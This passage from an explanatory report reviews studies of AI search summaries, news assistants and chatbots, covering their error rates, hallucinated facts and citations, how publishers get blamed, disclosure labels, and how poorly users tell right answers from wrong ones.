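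Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. It prefers a corrected version by its own researchers that has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 percentage points, so errors in the questions probably don't change the result much.

The objection that the test questions don't represent ordinary searches is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so they are harder than a random selection. The test was also meant for models without internet access, and searching makes the questions easier. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 working alone gave incorrect information 28% of the time. The 9% error rate therefore describes how AI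 Overviews handle tricky questions with short, definite answers. It could be too high for everyday questions and too low for medical ones, where a correct but incomplete answer can do harm.

The Decoder also notes that Oumi did not test how often people would find the right answer from ordinary search results. Without that comparison, Oumi's results cannot show whether AI Overviews leave people better or worse informed.

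### "Nine in ten right" and "millions wrong"

The Decoder's headline said that the summaries were right nine times out of ten. The *Times* pointed out that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that it gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation is simple:

5 trillion searches ÷ 8,760 hours = about 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 9% = about 51 million wrong answers an hour

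This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, but many don't. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 queries from collections of real searches in late 2024 and got a summary for 42% of them in the United States. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got one for 13.7% of them overall, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

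| Searches that show a summary | Source of the figure | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumption behind the headlines | 51 million |
| 42% | Li and Aral | 22 million |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues | 7 million |

Neither sample represents all Google searches. Most of Li and Aral's queries were questions, which are more likely to bring up a summary, and half of the trending queries were about sports. All three rows also apply the error rate from SimpleQA to searches that may be much easier.

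News sites derived very different totals from the same test. TechSpot calculated more than 57 million wrong answers an hour by rounding the error rate up to 10%. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a maximum of 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour, which matches the calculation if half of all searches show a summary. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports millions of inaccurate answers a day near the top and tens of millions an hour a few lines later.

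Google's AI summaries can be right nine times in ten and still give millions of wrong answers. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the error rate, while a regulator worried about total harm needs the number of errors and some idea of how serious they are.

If 13.7% of searches showed a summary and 999 out of 1,000 summaries were right, Google would still give about 1.9 million wrong answers a day. A headline about millions of daily errors would therefore fit a system far more accurate than the one Oumi tested.

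Google has about 2.5 billion monthly search users. At 51 million errors an hour, the average user would get a wrong answer about every two days, and at 7 million an hour, about every 15 days.

### Newer tests give different numbers

Xu and colleagues also checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews against the pages they cited, and 11.0% lacked support. At least one cited page conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the cited pages didn't address the other 7.0%. The unsupported share is much lower than the 33% in Oumi's February test, but the two are hard to compare because Xu and colleagues asked about trending topics, while Oumi asked about obscure facts. Xu and colleagues also searched the full text of each page rather than the passages Google had linked to.

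The most recent large test, from September 2026, covered 3,611 health questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements attributed to them. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The AI Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

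Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade Google's AI Overviews on questions for which doctors had written marking schemes. The summaries earned 54% of the points for accuracy. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost points, so the score doesn't mean that 46% of what the summaries said was false. Of the 861 summaries graded on a general check for factual errors, 93% passed. But for 2,065 questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22% of the summaries for those questions made at least one such claim. A journalist could accurately report either the 93% or the 22% figure.

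These searches were also atypical, with a median length of 31 words, and the doctors' marking schemes rewarded longer answers than AI Overviews usually give. But parents' searches may raise similar problems. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. According to Agnoli and colleagues, the study found that the vast majority of the summaries lacked basic medical safeguards.

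### How many people read the summaries and check them

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results. Sixty percent said they did, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The question doesn't distinguish people who glanced at one summary last year from people who rely on them every day.

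People can read AI summaries without trusting them much. In a Pew survey from August 2025, about half of the people who had seen the summaries said they had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. We can't compare "some trust" with a 91% accuracy rate, so we can't tell from these answers whether people expect too much of the summaries or too little.

Browsing records show more clearly that few people check the sources. Pew tracked the Google searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, participants clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Summaries may appear more often for some kinds of questions, so this comparison doesn't prove that they reduced clicking. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment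 in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied.

People who read only the AI summary have fewer chances to notice a mistake, though stopping there can be sensible when little depends on the answer, such as the year a museum opened. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the AI Overview's answer was that there were no credible reports of his death. Punwasi noticed the error because a newspaper headline about the death appeared directly below.

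Opening the links is also a weaker check on a summary's answer than it seems. In Oumi's February test, about 8% of all claims came from summaries that answered the question wrongly. The share was about 6% among claims that the sources supported and about 12% among unsupported claims. A reader who opens a link and finds no support for a claim has therefore learned only a little about whether the main answer is wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the sources supported a summary and how accurate it was, and summaries without any sources scored about as well as the rest. Looking for the answer on an independent page would be a better test.

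### Links raise trust even when they are broken

Li and Aral tested what makes people trust a search summary. Between March 20 and April 2, 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Participants rated whether each answer was accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

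Participants were randomly assigned to six groups. One saw plain AI answers. Another saw the same text styled as an ordinary Google result and was told that AI had not written it. The other four each saw AI answers with one added feature: reference links, colored highlighting to show uncertainty, ratings said to come from other users, or an explanation of how the system works.

| Change from plain AI answers | Effect on trust (1–7) | Effect on willingness to share (1–7) |
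|---|---|---|
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of how it works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search. The evidence is weak, because the gap is only 0.04 points and is not statistically significant in one of their robustness checks (p = 0.27). The difference in willingness to share the answers remains significant in the same check.

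In some answers, the researchers replaced one good link with one that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. This made no detectable difference to trust, even though participants who had links spent about six seconds longer on each question. Links therefore raised trust slightly without helping people tell well-sourced answers from badly sourced ones, though participants might have noticed if every link in an answer had been bad.

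To highlight uncertainty, the researchers marked statements orange if they had found conflicting evidence online and green if the statements had valid references. Some answers had both colors and others had only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange. If participants saw roughly equal numbers of each kind, they must have trusted answers with both colors almost as much as plain ones. That fits poorly with the paper's claim that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low.

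People should have less confidence in an answer if other evidence contradicts part of it, so the loss of trust doesn't mean the highlighting failed. The experiment doesn't show whether participants doubted the orange statements and kept their confidence in the rest, because they rated each answer as a whole.

All of these effects are small on a seven-point scale, and Google was still testing its AI search at the time. The experiment ended six weeks before AI Overviews launched, so it shows how people reacted before they had heard about the AI's suggestion to put glue on pizza.

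### Did the ridicule change anything?

Publicity about the wrong answers led Google to restrict its AI summaries within two weeks of their launch and publicly explain what had gone wrong.

There is no sign that publicity about the wrong answers drove many people away for long. AI Overviews expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025, according to Xu and colleagues, and Google reported more than 2 billion users in July 2025. But those figures mostly reflect Google's decision to show the summaries to more people, and the user count includes people who distrust the summaries and scroll past them.

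Pew's 60% is better evidence because it counts people who say they read the summaries, but Pew has no matching figure from before the glue episode. The jokes could have slowed the growth in readership. People also click on fewer links, which is the clearest sign that they rely on the summaries, but this doesn't show that they trust them as much as they would have after a smooth launch.

Two years after the glue episode, Ortiz (2026) describes in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* routinely trusting whatever the AI said, and clicking on the *Times* report as soon as it appeared. Publicity may have more effect on people who follow it closely, and Ortiz covers AI for a living. If the early errors had taught the public to be careful, Ortiz should have learned to be careful too.

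The glue answer was also a poor guide to which answers to check. People could learn from it that AI Overviews sometimes repeat jokes, a problem Google soon made less common. Those who then watched for absurd answers would have had no reason to question a plausible range for a liver test.

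## AI errors in the news and the blame that falls on publishers

People who saw Google's AI recommend glue on pizza mostly blamed Google. But when an AI system misreports a news story, people can blame the newspaper or broadcaster that reported it correctly, because the AI's answer often names that outlet.

### A headline the BBC never wrote

In December 2024 Apple launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in Britain. One feature condenses several notifications from an app into one. That week it turned a group of BBC alerts into a notification that began "BBC News, Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The rest of the notification, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

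The BBC asked Apple to fix the problem, and Apple declined to comment. A month earlier, a ProPublica journalist had posted a screenshot in which the same feature summarized a *New York Times* alert as "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Willison believes a small language model on the phone writes these summaries, and argues that it is irresponsible to summarize headlines this way without human review. That standard would rule out the feature, since nobody can review the notifications on every phone. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. It later brought them back as an option, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

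Apple has not said how many users reported bad summaries, so nobody outside the company can work out an error rate. An icon marked the notifications as summaries, but a reader who didn't recognize it had good reason to think the BBC had reported the shooting. If they later learned that the story was false, but not that Apple's software had written it, they would have trusted the BBC less because of Apple's mistake.

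### How assistants handled 30 news questions

The BBC was already testing how chatbots reported its journalism. In February 2025 it published a study in which 51% of answers from four AI assistants had significant problems. In a reply quoted in Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy*, OpenAI said ChatGPT helped 300 million people a week discover quality content.

The BBC then repeated the test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences, and the broadcasters added a request to use their own reporting where possible.

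Journalists from the broadcasters scored 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions that the cited source did not contain. On each point, they marked the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. The EBU and BBC define a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had a problem of some kind.

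| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the overall rate considerably; the other three assistants together had significant issues in about 34% of answers. All four had accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%. Someone who heard that one assistant had got the news wrong could reasonably expect factual errors from the others at about the same rate, but not that all of them would share Gemini's sourcing problems.

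The full title of the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) adds that they do so 45% of the time. This overstates the result, because an answer could count toward the 45% for lacking links even if everything in it was true. Significant problems with facts or quotations appeared in 20% of answers.

One in five is still a lot, and some of the errors were basic. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, more than a month after his death. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment about Elon Musk as fact. Google's search summaries had earlier done the same with a joke about glue.

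Other errors could have caused trouble for a broadcaster. ChatGPT cited the BBC when it said that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man who had spent 38 years in prison for the crime. According to the BBC's article, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The journalist who scored the answer called it unfair to the police and thought it would lead to an editorial complaint.

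The totals depend heavily on the choice of questions. 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant issues other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The scorers worked for organizations that want regulators to act against AI companies, and they scored no human-written answers for comparison.

The assistants had improved since the first study. Among the answers the BBC tested, the share with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the first study used paid versions of some assistants.

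The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the study does not seem to have been repeated in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 results in July. The broadcasters collected the assistants' answers for that study in May and June 2025, so the results can't show how often current assistants misreport the news.

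### Whom readers hold responsible

Alongside the study, the BBC published a survey of 2,000 people in Britain. Just over a third said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, and almost half of those under 35 did. In a Pew survey that year, far fewer Americans said they trusted AI search summaries a lot, but the two surveys asked different questions.

Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, reports survey answers about who should be responsible for AI errors in the news. In the survey, 36% said AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, 31% wanted the government or regulators to set and enforce rules, and 23% said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when an AI summary introduced the error. When asked directly whether the news source should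 be held responsible, 35% agreed.

Some of those people may have assumed that publishers can control what an assistant does with their articles. Publishers can sometimes block an assistant or negotiate terms, but the BBC had no say in how Apple's software condensed its alerts.

In the same survey, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Like the participants in Slovic's study of nuclear power, they were predicting their own reactions. Actual trust in news outlets shows no obvious damage so far. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) summarizes the Reuters Institute's annual survey, in which overall trust in news was the lowest since 2015 but trust in most individual news brands held up. But only 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier, so even a large effect on those users might not show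 up in the averages.

A publisher's reputation also affects trust in the AI answer. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in Britain. When people completely trusted the cited outlet, more than 90% trusted the answer, compared with about 25% when they were neutral and about 10% when they completely distrusted the outlet. The survey was for a trade association of publishers, which have an interest in showing that AI companies need them.

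A good newspaper's name is a sensible reason to trust an AI assistant's answer only if the assistant reports the newspaper's articles correctly. In the EBU and BBC study, 12% of the answers that contained direct quotations had significant problems with them, and some of the quotations appeared to be invented. A reader who trusts an answer because it cites the BBC is judging the BBC's reliability, when the assistant may have introduced an error. The publisher's reputation then leads the reader to overtrust the assistant, and if the error comes out, the publisher may share the blame.

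### Invented books and faulty local news

Publishers also print AI errors themselves. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist, including *Tidewater Dreams*, a supposed novel by Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and had not checked it. The newspapers had bought the supplement from a syndication company, King Features, and printed it without catching the errors.

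Readers had much better reason to blame these newspapers than to blame the BBC for Apple's headline. The papers chose to print the list under their own names, and a quick search for any of the ten titles would have exposed the problem. Readers could fairly conclude that nobody had checked the supplement, but the list was weak evidence about the reporting in the rest of the paper, which other people had written and edited.

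In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labeled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 4.0% a mixture of human and AI writing.

The researchers then checked 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 100 labeled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second, using "hallucinated" in both cases for factual errors such as wrong statistics, misdated events and made-up quotations. One article said 52% of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance program, when the figure was 19%. Another, about the history of the newspaper that published it, said the paper came out in print five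 days a week, when it came out twice a week.

A difference of 41 to 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the samples are so small that AI-labeled articles could plausibly be about 3 to 20 times as likely to contain a false claim.

The labels are probably good enough for this comparison. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release, so few of the articles it called AI-generated are likely to be human work. The amount of AI writing it missed is harder to estimate. A rival detector agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels, partly because the two classify mixed texts differently. Two of the paper's authors work for Pangram's maker.

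The bigger difficulty is that AI-labeled articles come disproportionately from small newspapers. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. A paper with few editors may be more likely both to use AI and to miss mistakes, whether AI or a person made them. The sample also leaned toward small and local papers and left out most papers without an automatic news feed. The results therefore show that AI-labeled articles in these papers deserved less trust, but not how much of the difference AI caused.

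If both groups of 100 were typical, articles labeled human-written would still account for about two thirds of the faulty ones (leaving aside mixed articles), because they outnumbered articles labeled AI-written 17 to 1. A reader who blamed AI for every mistake in the local paper would then usually be wrong.

### What happens when newspapers label AI writing

Readers of these newspapers could rarely tell which articles to doubt. Russell and colleagues examined 200 AI-flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and 193 contained no disclosure of AI use. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers, and two others prohibited AI use.

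Publishers have a reason to keep quiet about using AI. In *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (2022), Longoni, Cian and two colleagues found that people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, even if the headlines were true. Altay and Gilardi later found that an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in headlines whether or not they were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. They traced the reaction to readers' assumption that AI had done everything without human supervision.

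Toff and Simon found that readers trusted whole articles less when they were labeled as AI-generated, but did not judge them to be less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources reduced the effect.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps for a label to give more detail than "AI-generated". They used ChatGPT to edit or rewrite real news articles about politics and lifestyle and recruited 40 people to read them. Everyone first read four articles without a label. For the next two sets of four, one group saw a single line saying AI had helped to edit or generate the article. The other group saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

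After each article, readers rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was and could spend a token to see its source. After each set of articles, they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet behind it. The researchers excluded six people who had missed a label, leaving 34.

| Label | Trust in the article (3–15) | Articles whose source readers checked | Would subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
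| None | 10.26 | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 10.43 | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 9.94 | 46% | 28% |

The evidence is thin for Prajod and colleagues' conclusion that detailed labels lower trust and short ones do not. Trust fell significantly only for lifestyle articles, and the overall drop in subscriptions under detailed labels was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Everyone read the unlabeled articles first, so people may have behaved differently later because they were tired or had worked out the experiment's purpose. The two kinds of label differed in content as well as length, so readers could have been reacting to the description of the AI's role rather than to the amount of detail.

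The interviews make it harder to interpret the increase in source-checking as a success for the AI label. More participants said they had checked a source out of interest in the topic (22) than because of trust (19), and some had just wanted to try out the tokens or use one on the last article.

Labels would probably have less effect outside the laboratory. Six of 40 people missed at least one label, even though it was at the top of the article and the researchers had told them to read it.

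### The dilemma, and the case for disclosure

In these experiments, an honest label made people trust accurate work less. This is unfair to a publisher whose editors check every line. But readers can't see the checking, and in the newspapers that Russell and colleagues studied, AI-labeled articles were worse on average. Lower trust in such articles as a group can therefore be well calibrated, even if it is too low for many of them.

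A publisher that doesn't label AI-generated articles avoids the penalty because readers can't tell them from human-written ones. At the rates in that study, again leaving out mixed articles, those readers should expect a false claim in about 7% of articles. That estimate is slightly too high for human-written articles (5%) and far too low for AI-generated ones (41%). A reliable label would let readers be more careful with AI-generated articles without doubting human-written ones.

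Voluntary labels can also shift trust in the wrong direction. Suppose one newspaper checks and labels its AI articles, while another prints unchecked AI articles without labels. Readers who trust labeled articles less and assume that people wrote the rest will trust the careless paper more. The careful paper then has an incentive to drop its labels. A disclosure rule for all publishers would remove that incentive. Of Prajod and colleagues' 34 participants, 24 favored government regulation of disclosure, though some doubted that anyone could enforce it.

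Disclosing AI use is worthwhile even if it somewhat lowers trust in publishers, because readers who trust an article only because they don't know how it was made may lose that trust when they find out. No experiment here tested what happens when readers discover hidden AI use. The court cases offer a loose parallel, since judges often punished lawyers more for concealing fabricated citations than for filing them.

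Readers also want to know when outlets use AI. In a study by Prajod and colleagues, 22 participants preferred the detailed disclosure label and 11 preferred the short one. Eight of those 11 suggested a short label that people could open for more information. Half of the participants said they thought better of outlets that disclosed their use of AI, although fewer people chose to subscribe after seeing the detailed label.

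Toff and Simon's result suggests listing an article's sources in the label, so that readers have something to check as well as a reason for doubt. For the summer reading list, a link to each book's publisher would have been enough. Anyone trying to add those links would have found none for ten of the 15 books, because those books did not exist.

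## Whether chatbot users can tell right answers from wrong ones

Anyone who doubted the invented book list could have looked up a title, but people who ask a chatbot a question often judge the answer by its wording alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people judge answers this way and whether different wording would help.

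### The model's confidence and the user's

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence on a multiple-choice question by the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D as its next token. Users normally don't see these probabilities. For questions with short written answers, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" to measure its confidence.

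In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The researchers could compare the model's confidence, the participant's estimate and whether the answer was right.

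The calibration gap is the difference between the user's calibration error and the model's. To find the error, the researchers sorted answers into bands by confidence and compared each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose a user is 90% confident in half the answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% confident in the other half, of which 50% are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10, or 20 percentage points. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, users' calibration error was about 29 points. For all three models, users' error was much larger than the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because users were too confident.

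The choice of questions probably made users look worse at judging answers. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that was usually right would have expected higher accuracy.

The discrimination gap is harder to explain away like this. Discrimination is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

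| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities gave useful information about which answers were wrong. People who thought they knew a subject well did not do clearly better than others (0.600 against 0.579 for GPT-3.5).

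These models are old. If a newer model is right more often, users can't overestimate its accuracy by as much, but its remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot.

### Longer explanations and better-matched wording

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, and varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

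The 179 participants trusted an answer less when its wording was uncertain. They trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

Participants saw each kind of wording about equally often, whether or not the model was confident. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, with "not sure" below one confidence threshold, "sure" above a higher one and "somewhat sure" in between. Among these ratings, both gaps were narrower than in the first experiment for all three models.

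This is a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People might learn to rely on such wording once they found it informative, or they might stop noticing it.

Matched wording also didn't improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Recognizing a doubtful answer is of little use without a better source. In ordinary use, people can look the answer up, so the benefit may be larger.

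Showing people confidence scores has a similar limit. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes research in which the scores improved people's calibration but not their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

When a chatbot says how sure it is, its answer may not reflect its internal probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple program could predict a model's accuracy on a question from the model's internal activity, even when nobody had asked about confidence. The model's stated confidence was nearly unrelated to that internal signal. Adjusting the model's activity brought the two closer together.

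Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes, but didn't test either. One is that companies train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

### Medical answers

Users who can't recognize a wrong medical answer can come to serious harm. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest, which physicians had sorted into accurate and inaccurate. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the accurate AI answers higher than the doctors' answers and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors', and many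 said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right next step, such as seeing a doctor, 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. They did no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would.

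Much of that gap may not come from users failing to spot errors, because they can also leave out a symptom or overlook a correct suggestion. But the gap shows that a model's test score can greatly overstate how often its users reach the right answer.

Physicians can also be misled by a chatbot's errors. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked on six fictitious cases. All could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those whose version of ChatGPT contained deliberately inserted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

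Few people who use chatbots for health find the information unhelpful. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 American adults. It found that 34% used chatbots for health, and a quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms. Among the health users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful.

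A wrong answer can seem helpful, particularly if it is clear and calming. Many minor illnesses clear up whatever the patient does, so someone who followed bad advice may recover and credit the chatbot. People also value things besides accuracy: 28% of adults said they used chatbots to get health information quickly, and 22% because it was cheap or free. People who found the answers useless may have stopped using chatbots for health, and Pew didn't count the opinions of any who had.

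Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues as direct evidence that users' satisfaction does not always match their accuracy. People chose between cars using either ordinary search or a search tool based on a language model. They reported a better experience with the language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

### After people notice a hallucination

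Many people have caught a chatbot making something up. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who had used a chatbot, 68% said they had personally encountered hallucinations. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the survey's percentages don't represent the public.

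Among respondents, 49% said the errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant loss. Some of those whose trust was unchanged had been skeptical from the start, so unchanged trust doesn't necessarily mean that people ignored the errors.

Ryser and colleagues also found that trust depended on how much the answer mattered. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would be harmless, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. This makes sense as a rule for deciding when to check, but taken literally it is poor calibration, because ChatGPT doesn't become more accurate when less is at stake. About half of participants said they checked answers selectively, 38% said they always did and 11% said they never did. Some said they checked everything but also admitted that they accepted ChatGPT's summaries without checking them.

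The researchers call these adjustments calibrated trust. The survey can't confirm that, because it didn't measure how often ChatGPT was right for these people or whether they checked its wrong answers.

A few participants learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey. One, who had asked ChatGPT to summarize many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust," and wondered whether to stop using it. The example showed these participants a kind of error but not how often it occurred, much as a news story might.

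Chatbots often apologize when users point out a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught a chatbot making one of three mistakes. It got the time of a reservation wrong, suggested she go into nursing or teaching because she was a woman, or cited an article that did not exist. Participants chose between three kinds of apology, two at a time: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the mistake and one that expressed sympathy.

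Overall, people preferred the explanation. But for the biased career advice they preferred sympathy, and some thought blaming the training data sounded like an excuse. For the invented article, they had no clear preference.

Participants were about equally bothered by the three mistakes, but they were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented article than after the wrong time. This is sensible, because anyone can mix up time zones, but a made-up article suggests that the chatbot's other references may be made up too.

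The experiment measured which apology people liked, not whether it changed their trust. If an apology restored trust without making the next answer more accurate, it could leave the user worse calibrated. The explanation for the invented article at least included the useful fact that the chatbot hadn't looked anything up.

### Programmers

Programmers discover many AI errors quickly, because faulty code often fails when they run it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33% trusted it. Two thirds complained about answers that were almost right. The questions covered AI output in general, so the answers don't show whether programmers know which code to test most carefully.

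AI users can misjudge how much it helps them. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had reduced the time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

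That slowdown is not a guide to current tools. In February 2026 METR reported that developers who returned for a second study needed about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered this figure unreliable because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

The gap between belief and measurement in the first study is still relevant to patients who use chatbots. Developers saw the AI's mistakes but not how long the same task would have taken without it. Patients who find a chatbot helpful similarly don't know what would have happened if they had asked a doctor.

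### Do warnings help people discriminate?

A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is the simplest way to tell users about its failures. It could help them catch wrong answers or make them doubt right and wrong answers alike.

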